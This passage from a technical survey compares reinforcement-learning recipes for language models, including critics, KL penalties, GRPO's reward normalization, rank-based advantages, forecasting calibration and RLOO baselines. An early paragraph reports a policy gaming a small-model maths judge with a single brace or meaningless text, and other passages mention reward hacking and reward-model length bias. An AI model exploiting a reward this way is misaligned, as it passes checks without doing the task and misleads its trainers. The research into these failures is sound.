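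Reward type explains less of the disagreement about critics. With a learned reward, the critic can start from the reward model's weights, which are a good initialization. A checker is a script and has no weights to reuse, but a team using one can pretrain its critic on sampled responses, so the learned reward's advantage may be small.

The weakest step in the explanation is from "a learned reward is imperfect" to "it needs a KL penalty". In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the large model's score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as early stopping, though they warn that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. They set the penalty to zero in all their other runs. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the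 damage from a bad reward without improving the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits the size of the policy's change but not its direction, so it offers little protection if a small change is enough to exploit the reward. The safer prediction is that a learned reward needs some limit on movement, which could be a penalty, early stopping or fresh comparisons.

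A KL penalty can still be useful when the checker is correct. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for using one: it keeps the policy's output varied, it keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic. Only the second reason depends on the reward model's accuracy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that without the penalty, the objective doesn't refer to the starting model, so the policy may forget what it had learned.

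The explanation also applies only when the checker is accurate. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small language model judged whether maths answers matched the reference. The policy learned to pass this check with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of meaningless text, and training collapsed. A team could describe that run as RLVR, but its reward had the weaknesses of a learned reward.

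### Training regime

The regime affects how noisy the gradient is, regardless of how the reward is computed. Ahmadian and colleagues observe that earlier failures of REINFORCE on language tasks came from models with random or weak initial weights. A pretrained and fine-tuned model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradient estimates should vary much less. Bootstrapping from a critic would then add bias to remove noise that was never a serious problem. This argument doesn't depend on a learned reward, although their experiments used one.

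Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, argue that no estimator is best everywhere. Their starting point is the expected squared error of a gradient estimate,

$$\text{error} = \lVert \text{bias} \rVert^2 + \frac{V}{B},$$

where $B$ is the number of responses per update and $V$ is the variance contributed by one response. A larger batch shrinks the second term but not the first. Suppose a critic-based estimator has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 100, while a critic-free one has no bias and a variance of 400. The two are equally accurate when $1 + 100/B = 400/B$, at a batch of 300. The critic wins below that size and loses above it.

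Longer responses move the crossover. Wei and colleagues show that, for a reward between 0 and 1, an upper bound on the critic-free estimator's variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. If responses become four times as long and both variances in the example quadruple, the crossover moves from 300 to 1,200. Most of their training results, from simulated control to terminal agents, fit this explanation.

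From this alone, one would expect critics in RLVR, where responses are long, and not in RLHF, where they are short. In practice the opposite has happened, and batch size does not explain it. Ziegler and colleagues, in their work on summaries, and the DAPO team both used 512 responses per update.

The bootstrapping setting, $\lambda$, may explain the conflict better. GAE weights the final reward by $\lambda^{T-1}$ in the first token's advantage, where $T$ is the length of the response. With the usual $\lambda = 0.95$, that weight is about 7% for a 53-token summary but below $10^{-22}$ for a 1,000-token answer, so the training signal for the longer answer's early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic's value estimates. A team that kept the RLHF default for long reasoning tasks could therefore see PPO fail and wrongly blame the critic instead of $\lambda$.

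For the KL penalty, the starting model may matter as much as length. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, kept a small penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$) in long training runs on maths, code, puzzles and other checkable tasks. It says that the case for removing the penalty often applies to base models before any supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA's model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, and the team found that the penalty helped keep training stable and output varied. This is consistent with the split between the two literatures, since most of the RLHF studies, unlike DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DAPO, began with fine-tuned models. Reward type is a poor explanation of NVIDIA's result, because its rewards were verifiable.

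The NVIDIA team also periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, because a fixed one increasingly held training back. With a learned reward, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that such resets worked better than lowering $\beta$. If resets help with both kinds of reward, the problem they solve probably comes from the length of training.

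The effect of normalization also depends on the regime. With a binary reward, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call a difficulty bias. If most questions have success rates near one half, the division mainly changes the overall step size. It matters more when the questions are very easy or very hard for the starting model, and larger groups allow more extreme weights.

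This explanation is hard to test because it can account for almost any result. If a critic helps in one study and not in another, the two studies will always differ in length, batch size or model. The explanation becomes testable only when someone predicts beforehand how a change should affect the result, as Wei and colleagues do for batch size.

### Implementation and measurement

Reward type cannot explain why RLVR studies disagree. *DAPO* keeps standard-deviation division and Liu, Chen and colleagues remove it, though both trained on maths with a rule-based reward. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) list several similar contradictions in work on reasoning models, including over whether to normalize rewards within a group or across a batch. They think the studies probably disagree because they used different experimental settings, training data and initial models.

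Sometimes two teams use the same name for different quantities. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch with no reference model, and the KL penalty in its GRPO runs measured distance from the policy that had just produced the data. That penalty works more like ratio clipping. The paper reports that GRPO collapsed under a sparse reward when the penalty was removed, but this does not directly contradict *DAPO* because the experiment did not test whether to stay near a pretrained model.

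Code can also differ from the formula it is supposed to implement. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that several popular open-source versions of PPO all divided the loss by response length, which the PPO objective does not do. This means each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer is penalized a tenth as much as a token in a 1,000-token wrong answer, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. The division would do little harm in summaries of about 50 tokens. Teams also estimate the KL divergence in different ways, which affect the gradient differently.

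Even the same penalty with the same $\beta$ can restrain a policy by different amounts. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs differing only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so they adjusted $\beta$ during some runs. The penalty's effect can also depend on reward scale. In PPO with unnormalized rewards, giving a correct answer a reward of 10 instead of 1 makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward. In GRPO the same change has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor before the penalty is applied. A $\beta$ of 0.05 in a PPO paper therefore can't be compared directly with one of 0.001 in a GRPO paper.

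Finally, a reported gain may be real but limited to certain settings, or it may be due to chance. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that several surprising results appear only when the pretrained model is already good at the task, and notes that most of the evidence comes from Qwen models on maths. A comparison that uses only one seed or one training budget can also favour the worse method.

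If this explanation is right, disagreements should shrink when one team runs the competing recipes in the same code, with several seeds and models and equal tuning effort. The explanation gives no basis for predicting which recipe will perform best.

### What each explanation predicts

| Part | Reward type | Training regime | Implementation and measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation division | Harmful with a noisy learned reward, nearly neutral with a correct checker | Effect depends on question difficulty and group size, with either reward | Effect depends on whether the code normalizes by group or by batch, and small gains vanish with new seeds or models |
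| Critic | Somewhat more useful with a learned reward, which supplies good initial weights | More useful with small batches and long responses, if bootstrapping is light | Gap between PPO and GRPO shrinks once λ and the critic's training are well tuned |
| KL penalty | A learned reward needs some limit on movement; a correct checker does not | Useful from a fine-tuned start, unnecessary for long reasoning from a base model | Effect depends on the choice of reference, how the code computes the penalty, and the distance actually allowed |
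| Result that would count against it | Changing only the reward leaves the best settings as they were | Changing length, batch size or starting model under one reward leaves the best settings as they were | The conflict persists in shared code, across seeds and models, with equal tuning |

The most informative experiments are those for which the columns give different predictions. For the KL penalty, one could train a base model on long responses scored by a reward model, with and without the penalty. If dropping the penalty raised the reward model's score but lowered quality as rated by independent judges, that would support the reward-type explanation. If dropping it did no harm, that would support the regime explanation. For the critic, one could replace a checker with a reward model while holding response length and batch size fixed. The critic's usefulness should change if reward type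 explains the conflict, but not if the regime does.

Different explanations can hold for different parts of a recipe. Noise in a learned reward could be the reason to avoid dividing by the standard deviation, while long responses are the reason a critic with $\lambda = 0.95$ fails. Evidence about one part is therefore weak evidence about another. Even a single part can involve all three explanations. How well the KL penalty protects against a bad reward depends on the reward, how much it helps keep output varied may depend on the starting model, and how strongly it acts depends on the code. A run that does well without the penalty may never have had these problems, or something else, such as a higher clipping limit or earlier stopping, may have prevented them.

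## Scaling and normalizing the reward

Papers on RLHF and verifiable rewards recommend or reject "normalization", but the word refers to at least four calculations: shifting every score by a constant, rescaling scores by running statistics, whitening advantages over a batch, and dividing by the spread within a group. Each changes the update differently, so a result about one rarely applies to another.

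### Four operations under one name

For example, in a batch of two prompts, a reward model might score four answers to prompt A at 2.10, 2.05, 2.00 and 2.05, and four answers to prompt B at 1, 0, −1 and 0. The scores for A are nearly identical, while those for B differ much more.

Shifting subtracts one constant from every score. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. chose the constant so that human-written answers averaged 0. This loses no information, because comparisons between answers don't determine the reward model's zero point. With a good baseline, the shift doesn't affect the advantage either, because the reward and the baseline move by the same amount. A shift can still help early in PPO training, when the critic's predictions may otherwise be off by the whole constant. It also determines how an ordinary answer's score compares with a fixed penalty, such as −1 for an unfinished answer.

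Rescaling by running statistics uses the history of the training run. The recipe of Zheng and colleagues subtracts the mean of past rewards, divides by their standard deviation, and clips the result:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma(r)},\ -\delta,\ \delta\right).$$

At any moment, the recipe divides the rewards for all prompts by the same number, so the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards stay the same before clipping. The division does change the relative weight of the KL penalty, which the recipe adds afterwards. Clipping alters the reward more. If scores are normally distributed and $\delta$ is 0.3, about three quarters of them end up at one limit or the other, and a learned reward starts to resemble a pass-or-fail one.

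Whitening subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. PPO applies it after subtracting the critic's prediction for each answer. Without a critic, the batch mean may be the only baseline. According to Liu and colleagues in *Tricks or Traps*, REINFORCE++, a critic-free method from 2025, uses batch statistics on the theory that too much optimization within a single prompt encourages reward hacking.

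GRPO uses a separate mean and divisor for each prompt. The table shows these operations applied to the example, except for rescaling by running statistics, which depends on the run's history. For the shift, the table uses an assumed average reward of 1.5 for human-written answers.

| Operation | A, best answer | A, worst answer | B, best answer | B, worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
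| Shift by 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −2.50 |
| Whiten over the batch | 0.94 | 0.85 | −0.02 | −1.78 |
| Subtract group mean only | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| Group mean, group standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.41 | −1.41 | 1.41 | −1.41 |

Whitening over the batch gives even the worst answer to prompt A a positive score, because all of A's scores lie above the batch mean. This adds noise but hardly any bias, since subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. In the last row, the gap between A's answers is as large as the gap between B's, although it was originally a twentieth of the size.

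Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides its updates by the typical size of recent gradients, so it cancels much of the effect of multiplying every reward by the same constant. It can't cancel GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, because that changes the size of one prompt's update relative to another's.

### Early tests with PPO

Zheng and colleagues tried several of these operations in 2023, mostly on a subset of their Chinese data. Dividing rewards by the standard deviation of a rolling sum barely changed the course of training. Normalizing and clipping the reward steadied training for a while, but even at the tight limit of 0.3, KL divergence and the other warning signs kept climbing, so they expected training to collapse later. Looser limits let the policy change more and reach higher rewards, though they warned that higher rewards did not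 mean better answers. Normalizing and clipping the advantages in each minibatch had a similar effect to clipping the reward but was harder to tune.

The team also found that changes to the advantages conflicted with changes to the critic's loss. Training did converge when they scaled the reward and clipped the critic's loss, and when they normalized and clipped only the reward and the advantage. They advised against mixing the methods freely and preferred to adjust the reward.

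This result is now mostly of historical interest, since methods without a critic have no critic loss to clip. The team also judged these runs by their training curves rather than by the quality of the finished models, and none of the runs used GRPO's divisor, so the result doesn't apply to it. The result does show that adding one normalization step to a recipe tests that step only in combination with the others.

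### The objection to dividing by the group's spread

Liu, Chen and colleagues, whose paper on R1-Zero-like training argued against the KL penalty, also object to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With a pass-or-fail reward, a question that the policy answers correctly with probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a large group, the expected update for that question is therefore

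$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\right).$$

GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the success rate on a question, rather than the average of $p$ itself. This function is steepest near $p=0$ and $p=1$. Raising the success rate on one question from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 to its term in the objective, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.64, even though both improvements raise the average success rate equally. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this uneven weighting a difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

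Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's loss by its length, a step that DAPO replaces with averaging the loss over all tokens. When Liu and colleagues tested DAPO's averaging, it helped the pretrained Qwen3-8B-Base, but on the already fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, averaging answer by answer did better on most of the data.

The derivation of the difficulty bias is correct, but it doesn't show whether the bias is harmful. A team might want hard questions to count for more, but the same formula also gives more weight to questions the policy has nearly mastered, which is harder to justify. The argument so far also assumes a pass-or-fail reward, which limits how much the divisor can vary.

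### Learned rewards with small gaps

With a learned reward, the divisor can become almost arbitrarily small. Prompt A's scores have a mean of 2.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.035, so the best answer's advantage is

$$\frac{2.10 - 2.05}{0.0354} \approx 1.41.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the reward model is well calibrated, a lead of 0.05 corresponds to only a 51% chance that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The gap of 0.10 between the best and worst answers to prompt A corresponds to 52%, while the gap of 2 for prompt B corresponds to 88%. Dividing by the spread discards this difference in confidence.

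Li and colleagues make the point with their model of a score as true quality plus noise. Let $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ be the variance of true quality among the answers to one prompt, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the noise. After the division, the advantages for every prompt have a variance of 1, and the share of it that comes from noise is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}.$$

Suppose the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on every prompt. Noise then accounts for 0.5% of the reward variance on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.7, and all of the variance on a prompt where the answers are equally good. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation makes the two prompts contribute equal variance, whereas the noise-only prompt would otherwise contribute about a 200th as much as the other.

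The division multiplies a group's signal and noise by the same number, so it doesn't make any single group noisier. It does harm by shifting weight from prompts where the reward model's scores separate good answers from bad to prompts where they don't. A reward with small but reliable gaps would therefore benefit from the division, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their model also treats noise as random, whereas reward models tend to repeat the same mistakes. If a reward model gives longer answers an extra 0.05, the division would turn that bonus into a strong push towards length on every prompt where nothing else separates the answers.

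### The ablation with a reward model

Li and colleagues tested this while developing DARLING, a method that rewards answers for being both good and different from the others in their group. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chat logs. For each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored eight answers of at most 1,024 tokens each. All the runs averaged the loss over tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of the standard deviation from that of the length correction.

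The team judged the results on three benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o compares a model's answers with GPT-4-turbo's on 805 prompts, and the figure below is corrected for length. Arena-Hard 2.0 also measures a win rate against a fixed opponent, here on creative writing. NoveltyBench counts how many of a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. The team ran the test with plain GRPO and with two rewards that multiply the quality score by a measure of diversity. One measure was the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer, and the other came from a classifier that judges whether two answers mean the same thing.

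| Reward | AlpacaEval, with → without division | Arena-Hard, with → without | Distinct answers, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.74 → 52.57 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual phrases | 48.48 → 53.82 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning (DARLING) | 51.64 → 55.15 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Eight of the nine comparisons favour removing the division. The exception is a drop of 0.9 points on Arena-Hard, well inside that benchmark's margin of error of 3 or 4 points. The margins of error also overlap slightly for plain GRPO's 7-point gain, so any single result is weak evidence, and the consistency across three rewards is better evidence.

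However, removing the division restored little of the variety lost in training. The Llama model scored 5.28 on distinct answers before reinforcement learning and 2.08 after plain GRPO, and removing the division recovered only 0.2 of the loss. The score rose above its starting level only with the DARLING reward and the undivided advantage together.

A change in the relative strength of the KL penalty may also have contributed to the gains. These runs kept a small penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), and removing the division changes the size of the reward term relative to it. If the reward model's scores typically spread by more than 1 within a group, the penalty was effectively weaker in the runs without division. This is probably a minor factor at such a low $\beta$, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

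### The same change with pass-or-fail maths

For maths, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They tested it on four sets of competition problems, sampling 256 answers to each question. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single answer, and pass@128 is the estimated chance that at least one of 128 answers is correct.

| Test | Questions | Pass@1, with → without division | Pass@128, with → without |
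|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 19.51 → 21.15 | 53.33 → 55.13 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 7.14 → 7.04 | 26.72 → 25.45 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 30 | 24.66 → 24.45 | 63.24 → 63.02 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 42.27 → 41.36 | 70.37 → 69.89 |
| Average of the four | | 23.40 → 23.50 | 53.42 → 53.37 |

The averages barely change, but they combine a gain on AIME with small losses on the other three tests, and they give 30 AIME questions the same weight as 675 from OlympiadBench. If every question counts equally, removing the division lowers pass@1 by about 0.75 points instead of raising it by 0.1. The effect is still small and consistent with the paper's interpretation that the division neither helps nor hurts when the reward has no noise.

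The two tests are consistent with the noise explanation but don't prove it, because the maths runs changed more than the reward. They also used a pretrained model from another family, allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, had no KL penalty, and made four updates on each batch instead of one.

### Ranks in place of scores

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, start from the same worry about reward models and arrive at nearly the opposite remedy. Reward models learn from comparisons, they argue, so the order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size. Their method keeps only the order. The best of $G$ answers gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest sit at equal distances between them:

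$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\mathrm{rank}_i - 1)}{G - 1}.$$

Ranking four answers gives advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. This helps most when one score is far from the others. For scores of 5, 2.10, 2.05 and 2.00, GRPO gives the first answer an advantage of 1.73 and the other three between −0.54 and −0.62, so it hardly distinguishes among those three. Ranking separates them, which is useful if the outlying score is an artifact of the reward model and the other answers are in the right order.

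On prompt A, ranking does the opposite of what Li and colleagues recommend. It stretches a gap of 0.05 further than GRPO does, and it has to put the two answers that both scored 2.05 in some order, which separates them by 1.33. Choi and colleagues intend to amplify small differences, which they regard as reliable. But the order is least reliable when scores are close. If one answer is truly better by 0.05 and each score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the reward model ranks the pair correctly about 76% of the time, whereas at a true gap of 1 it almost never gets the order wrong.

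The experiments nonetheless favour ranking over GRPO. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization and chat, sampling eight answers to each of 128 prompts per step. They used GPT-5 to compare the ranking and GRPO models after equal numbers of steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model at a mid-range sampling temperature, ranking won 52% to 59% of the summarization comparisons and 46% to 56% of the chat comparisons. It also matched GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the steps.

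Part of that speed may come from larger updates. With eight answers, the squared advantages average 1.71 under ranking and 1 under GRPO, and Choi and colleagues connect the larger gradients to a faster rise in KL divergence. They compared ranking only with GRPO, which divides the advantage by the spread of the scores. Their results and those of Li and colleagues can therefore both be right, because each team found an alternative that beat dividing by the spread. Comparing ranks with undivided scores on the same reward model would test whether small gaps between scores carry useful information.

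### Question difficulty with a correct checker

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can affect training even in maths with an accurate checker, so noise in a learned reward can't be the only reason it matters. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on 5,000 easy problems and, separately, on 5,000 hard ones, normalizing rewards over the batch with and without this division. On the easy problems, the policy soon answered almost everything correctly, so the standard deviation became very small, and dividing by it made training less stable and the model less accurate. On the hard problems, the standard deviation stayed large and the division made little difference.

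Liu and colleagues compare this to the difficulty bias, but the mechanism is slightly different. A batch has only one divisor, so the divisor can't give one question more weight than another within that batch, but it can make all the updates larger as the success rate rises. The divisor is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.14 at 98%, which makes the updates about 3.6 times as large when the policy has the least left to learn.

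They then kept the group mean and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's. Using the batch's standard deviation worked better on both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter base models. It keeps the proportions between prompts and still controls the overall scale, as the first table shows. It outperformed GRPO and DAPO in their tests when combined with averaging the loss over tokens.

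*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends dividing by the group's standard deviation with an argument about curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the objective changes as the parameters change. A large step is safe where curvature is low, because the slope at the starting point remains a good guide, but it may overshoot where curvature is high.

A policy with one parameter illustrates the idea. Suppose its success probability is $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is also the variance of the reward. The curvature is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, whose absolute value never exceeds the slope. So when nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the curve is nearly flat and bends little. A larger update is then tolerable, and dividing by the standard deviation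 provides it. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified policy with many parameters. The convergence rate they guarantee for GRPO is faster than the one guaranteed without the division when the standard deviation, averaged over questions and training steps, is below 0.4. This average can't exceed 0.5, and it ended near 0.19 in one of their runs on a 7-billion-parameter model.

The first version of the proof requires that updates for different questions don't interfere. In measurements, this was roughly true at the start of training and less so later. To remove the requirement, the team designed a variant that picks each question with a probability proportional to its standard deviation and then divides by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update again points in the direction of the plain success rate. This answers the objection of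 Liu, Chen and colleagues, and each step still keeps its adapted size.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school maths problems, training with and without division by the group's standard deviation gave similar results for the first 100 steps. By step 300, training accuracy was higher with division, by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the gap then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the final differences between methods were within the variation between three random seeds, apart from a small lead for the new variant. In a single run on a harder training set, dividing by the group's standard deviation again gave better results on held-out problems.

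At 1.5 billion parameters, Ge and colleagues found that dividing by the group's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the batch's, whereas *Tricks or Traps* found the reverse at 4 and 8 billion. Both teams sampled eight answers per question, subtracted the group mean and used a rule to check maths answers, so the type of reward cannot explain the disagreement. They trained different generations of Qwen on different problems. But both papers find that the divisor's effect depends on how hard the training problems are for the policy.

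### Forecasts scored against real outcomes

Maths problems have fixed answers, so a correct solution earns the same reward every time. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied a reward that is just as verifiable but depends on chance. The policy states a probability $\hat p$ that an event will happen. Once the outcome is known, a script gives a reward of $\log \hat p$ if the event happened and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it did not. This is a proper scoring rule, so the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability.

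The first experiment used simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and a minimal model that could answer with any whole percentage from 1 to 99. The second trained Qwen3-4B on data from laboratory experiments that disturbed one gene at a time and measured the effects on the activity of other genes. The model had to forecast whether a given disturbance would have a strong effect. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

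| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Accuracy, simulated | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

In the simulation, GRPO pushed every forecast to 99% if the event was more likely than not and to 1% otherwise. Removing the division almost completely fixed the problem. Accuracy, which depends only on whether the forecast fell on the right side of 50%, was practically the same for every method, so a study that counted correct answers, as most work on reasoning models does, would have missed the problem.

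This happens because every forecast in a group is scored against the same outcome, so the divisor depends on that outcome. Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and the policy's three forecasts are 70%, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it doesn't, they are −1.20, −1.61 and −2.30, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Dividing by these standard deviations enlarges the advantage of a confident hit about tenfold, but the penalty for a confident miss only about twofold. The table gives each forecast's advantage averaged over the two outcomes.

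| Forecast | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.002 | −0.78 |
| 80% | 0.023 | 0.08 |
| 90% | −0.021 | 0.70 |

Without the division, the true probability does best. With it, the overconfident forecast wins easily.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. In a large group, they show, the division makes the policy aim at a distorted probability for each outcome $k$:

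$$\tilde q(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k},$$

where $q(k)$ is the best forecast given the evidence and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of rewards across forecasts when $k$ happens. (A small constant added to $\sigma_k$ prevents division by zero.) Putting the spreads from the example into this formula moves the target from 80% to about 95%.

When a policy's forecasts cluster closely around $\hat p$, the ratio of the two spreads is about $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, so the target's odds are the true odds multiplied by the policy's current odds. For an event with a true probability of 80%, the target's odds are always four times the current ones. Each time the forecasts reach the target, it rises again, until they reach the highest value allowed. Bereket and Leskovec saw this behaviour in the simulation.

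With several possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another, rather than cause overconfidence, according to Ye and colleagues. They trained the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air to search news articles and forecast events from a prediction market. In their ablation, too, the division worsened the probability scores but left the accuracy of the top choice largely unchanged.

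The source of the reward does not decide whether the division is safe. In both forecasting and maths, a script compares the policy's answer with a fact, yet the division did more damage in forecasting than in the chat experiments of Li and colleagues. The cause was also different. In the chat experiments, the division gave too much weight to prompts whose scores were close together and mostly noise. In forecasting, the noise is the outcome itself. This noise can be large, and the divisor changes with it, so the division alters which answer is best. In maths with a correct checker, the divisor can change how much a question counts but not which of its answers should be reinforced.

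Whether to divide therefore depends on whether the same answer could get a different score if scored again, and on whether the gaps between scores within a group are large compared with the errors in those gaps. With learned rewards, the gaps are often too small relative to the errors, so "don't divide when using a reward model" is a reasonable rule of thumb. But by this reasoning, division could work with a reward model whose scores are accurate and widely spaced, and might fail with a checker that makes random mistakes.

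## Baselines without a critic, and ratio clipping

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward before it divides by anything. Researchers have argued far less about this subtraction than about the division, and RLHF researchers had recommended nearly the same step a year before DeepSeek-R1. They had also concluded that ratio clipping hardly matters, but the RLVR evidence on clipping is more mixed.

### The 2024 case against PPO

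Ahmadian and colleagues tested how much of PPO was necessary for RLHF. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B to answer chat requests from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Each policy and its reward model started from the same fine-tuned model. GPT-4 compared the outputs with reference answers from the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

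| Method | Baseline | Summaries | Chat, Pythia | Chat, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient (λ = 1, no ratio or clipping) | Critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Running average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | The other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | Mean of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

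With four responses per prompt, RLOO beats PPO by 10 to 32 points, but removing the critic accounts for little of this gain. Vanilla policy gradient, which keeps the critic, already beats PPO by 3 to 20 points. Replacing the critic with a running average of past rewards (REINFORCE) adds at most 3 more. RLOO beats REINFORCE by 3.5 to 10 points, but it also samples two or four responses per prompt, so some of that gain may come from the extra data.

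The 32-point gap is probably due in part to a bad PPO run. Llama's chat answers averaged 16.5 tokens after PPO training, compared with 61 after RLOO, and the team tried three learning rates for RLOO but only two for PPO.

In a separate test, Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ in PPO using the Llama chat model. Reward rose with each increase in λ across the four values tried (0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1). They take this as support for their view that a fine-tuned model has little gradient noise for bootstrapping to remove. They also found that, after the first token, the model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely token and more than 90% on the top 16. However, the λ curves show the reward model's score, and the team did not study over-optimization.

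The team made two updates on each batch of responses. On average, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in a batch. Turning it off for both the policy and the critic did not lower the reward.

### RLOO and GRPO have the same baseline

In the example with four answers, RLOO's advantages were four thirds of the group-centred rewards, and a similar constant applies to any group size. Let $\bar R$ be the mean reward of all $G$ responses. The other responses' rewards then add up to $G\bar R - R_i$, so the RLOO advantage is

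$$A_i = R_i - \frac{G\bar R - R_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,\big(R_i - \bar R\big).$$

The multiplier is 2 for a group of two, 1.33 for four and 1.07 for sixteen. Zhou and colleagues point out that it amounts to a change in the learning rate. If the group size is fixed and GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, GRPO and RLOO have the same advantages up to a constant factor. They still differ in clipping, the KL penalty and how they average the loss.

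The algebra does not depend on where the rewards come from. Neither does a further result of Zhou and colleagues, which assumes only that the rewards are bounded. They compare the group mean with an ideal baseline, the policy's exact expected reward on the prompt. For one prompt, the squared error of the gradient estimate is

$$\frac{V}{G} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{G^2}\right),$$

where $V/G$ is the error with the ideal baseline. The penalty for estimating the baseline from a few samples therefore shrinks faster than the error itself. This doesn't prove that a critic is useless, because the ideal baseline here depends only on the prompt, whereas a critic can also read the partly written response.

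Larger groups are not always better if the total number of responses, $N$, is fixed, because they leave room for fewer prompts. The error is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(aG + V + \frac{c}{G}\right),$$

where $a$ measures how much the gradient varies from prompt to prompt and $c$ the cost of an imprecise baseline. The best group size is $\sqrt{c/a}$, whatever the budget. In practice the gains from larger groups seem to level off early under both kinds of reward. Averaged over the three settings in the table, RLOO won 61.3% of comparisons with two responses and 61.9% with four. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Groups of four did better than groups of two, and groups of eight added little, even though larger groups meant more responses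 in total.

### Two other substitutes for the critic

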